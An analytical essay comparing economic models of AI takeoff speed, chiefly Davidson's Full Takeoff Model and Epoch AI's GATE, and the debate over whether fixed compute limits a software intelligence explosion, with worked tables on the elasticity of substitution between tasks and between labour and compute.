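Investment raises all three factors. Spending on chips grows, developers devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to a single run, and research improves both chips and algorithms. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 5 doublings of operations per dollar and 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. In the research equation, λ/(1 − φ) is therefore roughly 5 for chips and 1.25 for algorithms.

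As effective compute rises, AI can perform more tasks. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do 20% of tasks would take 10³² operations and training AI that can do all of them would take 10³⁶. That is a 10,000-fold gap, though he considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people and animals suggest a gap of about 100-fold.

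AI then takes over part of the work in goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each area its own CES function. Higher output pays for larger training runs, while faster research increases the effective compute each dollar buys. AI from the next training run can therefore automate more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Davidson sets ρ at −0.5, which implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 2/3. He describes his evidence for this value as only weakly relevant.

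He also includes tasks that neither people nor AI can do by thinking alone, because they need equipment. His "wild guess" is that if the stock of equipment stayed the same, unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output about 6-fold and progress in hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, compute for experiments plays the same role as equipment.

### From investment to automation in GATE

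*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of this chain but lets investment respond to its expected return. A hypothetical planner divides world output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner cannot buy all the chips at once, because costs rise steeply when hardware expands faster than the supply chain can handle.

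Money also buys better hardware and algorithms. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues write their equation for the growth rate of efficiency, so their exponents need converting to fit the research equation. For software, λ is 0.14 and φ is 0.68, which makes λ/(1 − φ) about 0.44. This uses the same underlying estimate as Davidson's 1.25, but is much lower because the GATE team measure research effort, R, in dollars and assume that a 1% rise in spending adds only about 0.35% to research labour.

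The planner splits effective compute between training and inference. Up to a limit, a system that uses 100 times as much inference compute on a task matches one trained with 10 times as much compute, so the elasticity of substitution between the two uses is one. Beyond that limit, only a larger training run raises capability.

The resulting measure of capability determines the automated share, which starts at 10%. Once capability passes a threshold, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. With the default settings, each 10-fold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points.

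Within an automated task, AI and people are perfect substitutes, and the planner can run as many AI workers as the inference compute allows. Tasks are combined with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, then with physical capital to produce output, part of which pays for the next round of chips and research. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thought it modelled this loop from AI revenue to new chip factories better than earlier models had.

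Unlike Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE does not explicitly model automated researchers. Its research progress depends on dollars spent, with no distinction between work done by people and work done by AI. A low σ between tasks therefore slows research only indirectly, by reducing the output available for investment and the reward for automating more. In the Full Takeoff Model, it also slows research directly, because the tasks within research are complements.

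The two models are not independent. Epoch AI wrote the code for the Full Takeoff Model and ran its simulations, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. GATE borrows Davidson's idea of a compute gap between partial and full automation. So if the models agree, that is weak evidence for the assumptions they share.

### Where the values of σ come from

GATE's 0.61 comes from a review of published estimates by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, who put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues converted both ends of that range to ρ, averaged them and reported −0.65. The correct average is −0.69, which would make σ 0.59. Averaging the two elasticities directly would have given 0.66, almost the same as Davidson's value. These differences are small compared with the range GATE's users can choose from, 0.17 to 0.83.

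A bigger problem is that the published estimates are of σ between capital and labour as a whole, while the models need σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's argument suggests that σ between tasks is lower. If so, 0.61 is too high, and partial automation would achieve less than GATE implies.

The table applies the formula from Aghion and colleagues' model to both models' values and to the ends of GATE's range. It assumes that AI workers are unlimited and that people move freely to the remaining tasks.

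| Automated share | σ = 0.17 | σ = 0.61 (GATE) | σ = 2/3 (Davidson) | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 50% | 2.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 75% | 5.3-fold | 34-fold | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |

*Highest possible gain in the combined output of all tasks.*

At 50% automation, the two models' own values give similar answers, but the range of values GATE permits gives answers from about 2-fold to 64-fold. World output in GATE would rise by less than the table shows because physical capital also limits it. With the default σ and an unchanged capital stock, automating half of all tasks could raise output at most about 3-fold.

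### How long takeoff lasts, and how much σ between tasks matters

Davidson calculated takeoff in stages, adding complications as he went.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 |
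| Davidson's own median after adjustments | 3 |

*All figures are for tasks in the general economy.*

The simulations have a shorter median than the best-guess run partly because their median compute gap is about 2,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold. They also allow for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A tenth of the simulations fall below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

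Davidson tested how much each parameter affects takeoff speed by moving it from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap. σ, which sets how strongly unautomated tasks hold back research, ranked sixth. His summary gives this ranking but not the number of years each parameter adds. The ranking also depends on the range he chose for each parameter, so sixth place does not show that σ hardly matters.

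In his other results, with the best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the work, and about 5 if AI does some of it and σ is 2/3. A lower σ between tasks could lengthen the 5-year takeoff, but not beyond about 12 years if everything else stayed the same. This is because even at σ = 0, automating some tasks would speed up research by freeing people to work on the others.

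The GATE paper does not report how the length of takeoff changes with σ, although users can vary σ in the interactive version. The published results are mostly about economic growth. With the default σ of 0.61, Epoch AI found that world output could grow more than 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year required automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

These results are hard to take as forecasts. In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. In the same run, the planner immediately devotes a fifth of world output, almost $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch AI acknowledged when it announced the model that this was unrealistic. One reason it gave was that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, whereas real automation would often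 need robots or other equipment.

### Complementary tasks and complementary capability inputs

Suppose an AI system cannot learn to draft complex contracts without thousands of judgements by experienced lawyers, and nobody has collected them. In both models, the system learns to draft the contracts anyway once the effective compute of its training run crosses a threshold. Until then, lawyers do the work, and their limited time creates a bottleneck between tasks by holding back everything that depends on contracts.

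If compute and expert judgements are complementary inputs to AI capability, a system needs both to cross the threshold for automating a task. In legal work, for example, larger training runs help less and less when lawyers' judgements are in short supply. The share of tasks automated then stops rising, or rises only as fast as experts supply more judgements.

Complementary tasks and complementary capability inputs affect takeoff differently. When tasks are complements, the tasks still done by humans hold back output and research, but growth in effective compute automates more of them until none are left. A low σ between tasks can slow that growth by slowing research and investment, but it cannot change how much effective compute full automation requires. When the inputs to capability are complements, a slow-growing input can delay the automation itself. Changing σ between tasks in either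 model therefore does not test this kind of bottleneck.

Davidson lists data and training environments among the inputs he left out, and notes that, unlike some of his other inputs, high-quality data is not already doubling every one to three years. He suggests that a fuller model might have a gap that developers could cross either with more and better data or with more compute. More compute would help if the two were good substitutes, but it may not be enough on its own if they are complements. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues warn that leaving data out could make their timelines too optimistic, especially for complex tasks that require physical experience or experiments.

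### A worked example with a second input

Neither model contains the following example. Suppose takeoff requires a 10,000-fold rise in an index of capability, as in Davidson's best guess, and effective compute grows 10-fold a year, a little below the recent combined pace of training compute and algorithmic progress. If the index is effective compute alone, takeoff lasts four years.

The index is now a CES function of effective compute and a second input, X, with equal starting shares. X doubles every year and could stand for expert feedback, realistic training environments or anything else that developers cannot expand as fast as compute. The index and both inputs start at one, so after t years effective compute is 10^t and X is 2^t. Takeoff ends when the index reaches 10,000. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a 2,000-fold rise in the index, the median gap in Davidson's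 simulations.

| Index of capability | Years to a 10,000-fold rise | Years to a 2,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute only | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Two inputs, σ = 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Two inputs, σ = 1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Two inputs, σ = 0.95 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Two inputs, σ = 2/3 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Two inputs, σ = 0 | 13.3 | 11.0 |

*Length of takeoff when effective compute grows 10-fold a year and the second input 2-fold.*

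Complementarity explains only part of the delay. Moving from effective compute alone to two inputs at σ = 1 adds about two years because half of the index now grows more slowly. Lowering σ to 2/3 adds another five.

At σ = 2/3, extra compute barely shortens takeoff. Infinite compute could raise the index to at most four times the level of the second input, which quadruples in two years. Compute can therefore shorten takeoff by at most two years compared with fixed proportions, from 13.3 years to 11.3, and 10-fold annual growth already achieves almost all of that. If effective compute grew only 3.2-fold a year, the average pace in Davidson's simple calculation, takeoff would last 11.5 years. With effective compute as the only input, slowing its growth from 10-fold to 3.2-fold a year would double takeoff from four years to eight.

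The growth rate of the second input, by contrast, has a large effect on how long takeoff lasts. If the input grew 2.7-fold a year, as training text did between 2020 and 2024, takeoff at σ = 2/3 would last 7.9 years. If it grew 20% a year, takeoff would last 43 years. Nobody has measured σ or the growth rate for the kind of input that X represents, so the table can't be used to predict how long takeoff will last, but it shows how much the estimate can change when a model leaves such an input out.

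The example probably overstates the delay, because it keeps the 10,000-fold requirement after changing what the index measures. Davidson based his gap partly on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 was also trained on much more text, so the comparison already includes any drag from slower inputs at the time.

It might be fairer to calculate how long it would take to repeat the progress of the previous four years. Suppose the two inputs had equal shares at the start of those years and have grown 10-fold and 2-fold a year ever since. At σ = 1, repeating the gain takes another four years, so adding the second input causes no delay. At σ = 2/3, it takes 5.8 years, because the slow input has become more of a constraint by then. That 1.8-year delay is far smaller than the roughly seven-year gap between 4 and 11.3 years.

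### What would shorten the delay

Developers would have a strong reason to spend more on the slow input. In the example with σ = 2/3, a 1% increase in either input initially raises the index by 0.5%. After four years, 1% more compute raises it by 0.04%, while 1% more of the slow input raises it by 0.96%. If extra spending made the slow input quadruple each year instead of doubling, takeoff would last 5.7 years instead of 11.3.

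Money can do that for some inputs but not others. A company can hire more lawyers to judge contracts and pay programmers to build training environments. But it cannot pay to get the results of a two-year clinical trial in a week, and it can only hire as many experts as exist. A single large effort also helps less than lasting growth. If developers increased the second input 10-fold at the start and it then went back to doubling each year, takeoff would still last about 8 years.

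Better methods could also let developers do more with the same amount of the slow input. Suppose that every two years they halve the expert feedback needed for a given result. The effective supply of feedback then grows 2.8-fold a year, even though the number of judgements only doubles each year, and takeoff at σ = 2/3 lasts 7.5 years. Ho and colleagues' finding that algorithmic progress has mostly made better use of data, rather than of parameters, suggests that such gains are possible. Assuming them for every input would be risky, since a method that extracts more from each page of text may do nothing for the shortage of legal experts.

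AI could also produce the slow input itself, as it already can for tasks where a program checks the answers. If AI learned to judge contracts as reliably as a lawyer, compute could supply that feedback too. But a system that can't yet do a task well is often a poor judge of it, so for some tasks AI may become a reliable judge only after it has gained the capability its feedback was meant to help create.

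### Why one constant σ is crude

The example shares a weakness with GATE. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues describe their treatment of human and AI labour as "quite simplified", because one fixed parameter represents every way that tasks depend on each other. They expect the real patterns to be much richer and to change over time. For instance, drafting and research might substitute for each other fairly easily, while both still require somebody to take legal responsibility.

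A constant σ can mislead a forecaster even when it fits past data well. Suppose σ between effective compute and the second input is one for the first three years of takeoff and then falls to 2/3, perhaps because developers have used up the easy ways of replacing the second input with compute. A forecaster who fitted the first three years would expect takeoff to last 6.1 years, but it would last 7.9. The forecaster could not detect the mistake from the growth of the index until σ changed.

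Measuring all algorithmic progress with one number, the efficiency part of effective compute, creates a similar problem. A technique that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and a technique that creates a new ability both count as more effective compute, although only the second lets AI take over a task it could not do before. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues also cite work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, which found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Full automation in GATE takes at least 100,000 times as much effective compute as that. Adding more chips to the same run will not make up the difference, though better algorithms might.

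## The argument over compute for experiments in automated AI research

Suppose AI systems take over all the research at an AI company. Better algorithms would give the company more and better AI researchers, who would then find even better algorithms. This loop could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on its own without more hardware or human labour. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If experiment compute and cognitive labour (the thinking that people or AI systems do) are poor substitutes, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon gain little from adding AI researchers. In 2025, Epoch AI and Tom Davidson publicly disagreed about how soon the gains would become small.

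### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Erdil and Barnett set out the objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Epoch AI had earlier concluded that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input to research. Erdil and Barnett think it probably isn't the only input, because research also needs data from experiments.

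Their direct evidence is that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about 3- to 4-fold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how well thinking could replace experiments. They also point out that programming tools have automated much of the work in many sciences without dramatically speeding up progress.

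Erdil and Barnett admit that no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, exists for AI research, so they borrowed from other industries. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between capital and labour in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett argue that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved 10-fold. They accept that σ could be one or higher in AI research, but they treat an explosion as unlikely by default. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, later estimated σ from AI companies' data and got values above and below one, depending on how they measured compute.

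### The greatest speed-up that fixed compute allows

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note he described as rough. He asked how much faster software would improve if a company had unlimited cognitive labour and today's compute. Under the unlimited-input formula, the answer depends only on σ and on compute's share of research costs.

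He gave compute and labour equal shares. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds (59% to 75%) of research spending at leading AI companies.

| σ | Compute's share is 1/2 | Compute's share is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.70 | 5-fold | 2.6-fold |
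| 0.83 | 32-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.87 | 102-fold | 15-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 58-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

*Greatest possible speed-up of software progress with unlimited cognitive labour and fixed compute.*

Published estimates of σ, as Davidson understood them, run from about 0.45 to 0.87, so with equal shares the limit lies between 2-fold and 100-fold. He considers a limit below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible. He therefore finds σ below 0.77 implausible and doubts values below 0.83, though nearly all the published estimates are below 0.83. He thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

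The calculation derives σ from a belief about the maximum speed-up, and the result depends on the shares. If compute's share is two thirds, a 10-fold limit requires σ of 0.85 and a 30-fold limit requires 0.89. At that share, Davidson's view of what unlimited researchers could do implies a still higher σ, while the estimates from other industries imply that compute is an even tighter constraint than he calculated.

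Davidson also treats the speed of progress as proportional to research effort, R, which means that λ in the research equation is one. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in R speeds up progress only 8-fold.

His figure does not directly test Erdil and Barnett's claim, because he calculated how fast efficiency could improve, while they were describing how far it could improve before the explosion stopped. He said he did not know where their figure came from.

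### Why Davidson expects thinking to replace compute

Some of Davidson's objections concern the borrowed estimates. In the data economists use, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in how clever they are or how fast they think. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

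Davidson also argues that substitution is easier in the long run. Jones suggested in 2003 that producers cannot use a sudden influx of labour well with their existing methods, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Factories might take decades to adapt, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might take days or weeks. In the extreme case, AI systems could replace an experiment entirely with thought by working through a neural network's arithmetic themselves. This would be impractical, but it shows that a fixed σ below one cannot hold at every mix of inputs.

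The long-run argument deserves less weight than he gives it. The published range he uses matches Knoblach and colleagues' long-run range, so it probably includes some of this adjustment already. New research methods also need testing, which uses scarce compute.

Davidson argues more specifically that a company with abundant cognitive labour could get more research out of its chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early, making every part of its software faster and learning from smaller experiments. He notes that washing-machine factories have no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so a σ measured in manufacturing may be too low for AI research.

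Better algorithms would also let a fixed supply of chips run more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, for example those that use 1% of a company's compute. More efficient algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer such experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This is decent evidence against a strict limit, but a single company may have run as many large experiments as before by spending more, so the worldwide count could be misleading.

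Some evidence supports the sceptic. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a literature review and some small tests by a researcher at the University of Chicago's XLab and his team. They found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past algorithmic advances, and could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. But that record shows how people made those discoveries, and a far larger research staff might need fewer large tests.

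Davidson's last argument is that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids heavy experiments. It might design better software around an existing model, or have the model generate data to train its successor. A CES function with σ below one assumes that the scarcest input limits research progress. But if researchers can choose among methods, the method with the highest σ matters most. This argument is strong if such methods can produce large gains, though a method that works well at first may run out of improvements.

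He concludes there is a 10% to 40% probability that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative and isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI about the outcome.

### The abacus laboratory and the growth of compute since 2012

Commenters on Davidson's note pointed out that the CES calculation itself can give absurd results. In a hypothetical laboratory with the staff of a modern AI company and only a man with an abacus for a computer, researchers who assumed equal shares and a σ of 0.7 would conclude that unlimited modern chips could speed up their work only 5-fold.

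Davidson answered that equal shares would be wrong there. The laboratory would gain little from another researcher, so compute's share would be close to 100%. If it were 99%, the formula would allow a speed-up of about 46,000-fold. He thinks equal shares are roughly right for today's companies, because they spend heavily on both chips and talented people.

A σ of 0.7 is harder to reconcile with the history of AI research. One commenter estimated that between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom, and 2025, experiment compute grew by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by three or four, so compute per researcher rose roughly 30,000-fold. If σ was 0.7 throughout and compute and labour have equal shares today, labour's share in 2012 was only about 1%. Doubling the number of researchers would then have made almost no difference, which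 is hard to believe. The same assumptions imply that compute's share of research budgets fell from 99% to a half, whereas Ho and Whitfill put it at about two thirds today. At σ = 0.83, labour's share in 2012 would have been 11%, which is easier to believe.

Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a low σ between labour and raw compute. The argument is weaker if the second input is the number of large experiments. That number may have stayed flat or fallen slightly, while he guesses that effective labour has grown about 10-fold. With a σ of 0.7, labour's share would then have fallen from 73% to 50% since 2012, which is not implausible. Compute budgets would also have had to rise just to keep the number of large experiments constant.

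Another thought experiment poses a problem for this version. A company has the same compute as OpenAI, but its staff think 10 times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one. Most people would expect it to progress far more slowly than OpenAI. If they are right, it would be a coincidence if the gains from faster and cleverer researchers ran out just above the level of present staff. A defender of the bottleneck could say that labour limits progress up to roughly today's level and compute limits it beyond that, but would need to explain why the change happens there.

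### How Davidson and Houlden allow for scarce compute

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden later modelled how far such an explosion would go. The model starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises cognitive labour 900-fold. They estimate a probability of about 60% that better software alone will then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it will produce more than ten. A "year of progress" is the amount made in a year at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so software alone must advance by six years' worth to produce three years of AI progress.

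Their model allows for scarce compute in several places. Experiment compute never grows, and research effort is

R = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5,

apart from constants. This is the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1. Each doubling of labour raises R by 41%, however scarce compute becomes, so research effort has no ceiling.

They also lower their estimate of the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when the cumulative labour put into research doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above one. They start from 1.4, an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition. They raise it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and to 4 to account for improvements made after initial training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute has stopped growing, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger machines on which new kinds of algorithm start to work. These two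 reductions for compute remove more than half of the estimate. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because discoveries tend to become harder. In the research equation, their median values are λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75.

Finally, they choose a cautious range for the initial speed-up of software progress, from 2-fold to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold. One source is a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied about 10-fold faster software progress when they were asked directly and about 28-fold when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. If progress is proportional to R and the shares start equal, a 10-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to σ of 0.83, and a 28-fold speed-up to σ of 0.99. The survey therefore cannot be used to tell whether σ is near the bottom or the top of Davidson's range.

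That difference has a large effect on the outcome. The table below uses a CES function instead of the Cobb-Douglas function. It keeps Davidson and Houlden's median λ and φ but omits their upper limit on how good software can become. Compute and labour have equal shares before automation.

| σ | Initial speed-up of software progress | Years of software progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.5-fold | 1.5 |
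| 0.83 | 4.0-fold | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 6.4-fold | 4.9 |
| 1 | 7.7-fold | no limit |

*Effect of σ when automation multiplies cognitive labour 900-fold and compute stays fixed.*

With σ = 1, software progress accelerates and would become infinite after about 11 months, so only the limits of software would stop it. With σ = 0.83, it starts at four times its previous speed and then slows down. Even with σ = 0.95, the first year brings less than the six years of software progress needed for three years of overall progress, mainly because 900 times as much labour has already pushed labour's share well below one half when the loop begins. Doubling the returns to research by raising φ to 0.875 only increases first-year software progress at σ = 0.83 from 2.3 years to 3.2.

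Davidson wrote in his earlier note that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. For research effort, the gap between the two ends of that range is already about 3-fold when labour has grown by three orders of magnitude, and 16-fold at five. This gap determines whether the loop accelerates, even though it looks small on a logarithmic chart.

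The table probably makes compute look too restrictive in one respect. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered the returns because compute is scarce, so reducing σ as well may count part of that scarcity twice. The table also assumes that better algorithms do not increase the supply of experiments.

### When better algorithms also stretch the compute

A CES function describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. It says nothing about whether earlier discoveries make the same chips more useful later. An alternative model includes both effects of better algorithms:

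dA/dt = θ·A^φ·[(compute × A^g)^(1 − a) × (labour × A^d)^a]^λ.

Here a is labour's share. The exponent d measures how much better algorithms increase effective labour, and g measures how much they increase effective experiment compute. With physical compute and the number of chips running AI researchers both fixed, the equation reduces to a constant times A raised to the power

φ + λ·[(1 − a)·g + a·d].

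Progress accelerates if this power is above one. Davidson and Houlden's model is the special case with g = 0, d = 1 and a = 0.5, and their median values give a power of 1.05. If g is 0.5 instead, the power rises to 1.2.

The two approaches can also be combined by putting a CES function inside the square brackets. With σ below one, research effort eventually grows at the pace of the slower of the two effective inputs. If experiments are the slower one, progress accelerates when

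φ + λ·g > 1.

The exact value of σ no longer affects whether progress accelerates in the long run, although it still affects the speed along the way. With the same λ and φ, progress accelerates only if g is above 0.42, which means each doubling of software has to increase the effective supply of experiments by at least a third. A low σ between labour and compute is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion.

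If only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, as the sceptic claims, then g is zero, and fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration for any σ below one. If experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative, g is positive. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by how much cognitive labour it is worth, doubles every three months, and that training efficiency doubles every six. Each doubling of software would then cut the compute an experiment needs by a factor of about 1.4, which puts g at 0.5. This is just above the threshold, so small changes in any of these guesses would reverse the answer.

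This model is no better tested than the CES function. Nobody has measured g, and it would probably fall as software approached the best that a given set of chips can run. Neither model includes the time experiments take. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to be made one after another.

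### Later replies from Epoch AI

Ho and Whitfill showed that compute could prevent an explosion even if σ is one. They took growth rates of 1.3 log points a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency from data on OpenAI since late 2022. With compute's share at two thirds, λ/(1 − φ) is 0.96, but that figure applies when both inputs grow. If only labour grows, the returns must be multiplied by labour's share of one third, which gives 0.32, far below the threshold of one. Their estimates from counts of published papers are higher before this correction, but also fall below one after it.

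They call the data flawed. OpenAI's researchers draw on ideas from universities and other companies, so the growth of OpenAI's own inputs may be a poor measure of the effort behind its progress.

In 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* revised the estimated speed of software progress and argued for another kind of compute bottleneck. Its author now estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The 1.1 log points in the earlier calculation correspond to a fall of only 3-fold a year. At 10-fold, the returns when only labour grows rise from 0.32 to 0.67. If compute's share is also one half instead of two thirds, they reach 1.07. The case against an explosion at σ = 1 therefore depends on the speed of software progress and compute's share, neither of which is known well.

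The new bottleneck is training compute, because some innovations improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Epoch AI cites experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations and including later improvements gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Much of the apparent progress from new discoveries may therefore come from using a few old ones in ever larger training runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, training runs would stop growing, and so would this part of the gains. Existing models of the explosion, including Davidson and Houlden's, do not represent this effect explicitly, although the reduction from 3 to 1.7 for fixed hardware covers something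 close to it.

The evidence for the new bottleneck is suggestive but limited. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend over five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved in the year before the post without much growth in training compute, and better data would more easily explain that improvement. If automated researchers could keep improving training data and practice tasks, they might avoid part of the bottleneck. In a reply to a reader, Epoch AI clarified that it doubts an explosion because both training and experiment compute are scarce.

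The 2026 post still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is within the 10% to 40% range Davidson gave for almost the same event.

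## Estimates from four AI companies of how well labour replaces compute

Epoch AI and Davidson based their arguments about σ on values from other industries because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from data on wages, staff numbers and computing at four AI companies. They found a σ of 2.58 when they measured compute as the total computation available for research, which means that labour replaces compute easily. The estimate fell to about zero, meaning that labour can't replace compute at all, when they instead used the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models.

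### When progress becomes explosive with fixed compute

Whitfill and Wu use the research equation and make research effort, R, a CES function of research compute and cognitive labour, with a weight of γ on compute. They suppose that somebody invents an AI system able to do everything a human researcher does. Effective labour is then

human researchers + A × inference compute / c,

where c is the effective compute that one AI researcher needs. The human workforce and all physical compute stay fixed, so only the quality of algorithms, A, can grow. Growth is explosive if its rate keeps rising without limit. Whether that happens depends on σ.

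| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Left-hand side at γ = 1/2 | Left-hand side at γ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one | φ > 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Above one | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

*The numbers use Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75.*

Better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers in proportion to A. If σ is above one, enough labour can drive research on its own, so R eventually grows as fast as A and λ applies in full. If σ is one, R grows only 1 − γ times as fast as A, where 1 − γ is the weight on labour. If σ is below one, the fixed compute limits how large R can get, so any lasting acceleration can come only from φ.

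That condition is much harder to meet. With φ above one, a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, even if research effort stays the same. A fixed team of people with a fixed set of computers would then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If φ is 0.75 and effort is constant, the growth rate of A falls by 44% each time A rises 10-fold.

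The conditions describe only the long run. An estimate of σ just below one would not rule out a very large burst of progress, because the ceiling on research effort is so high at such values.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

The definition of σ translates directly into an equation for what companies buy:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

Whitfill and Wu assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it does. They don't model how it chooses that amount, which depends on its plans and its investors. They also assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. They give each company its own constant, so they estimate σ from changes within companies over time, and a company that always used a lot of compute doesn't distort the result.

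The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The tables report 27 company-years, although the listed years add up to 25.

Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research. Training compute is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for the notable models a company released in a year, or the previous year's figure if it released none. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

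No company publishes its research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

### Why the definition of compute reverses the result

Larger models may need larger experiments. To allow for this, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments,

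E = x × research compute / training compute,

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run one thousandth the size of the largest model is informative enough, x is 1,000. A constant x has no effect on σ. The new measure adds training compute to the right-hand side of the regression, with a coefficient that should equal 1 − σ.

| Data used | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
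|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

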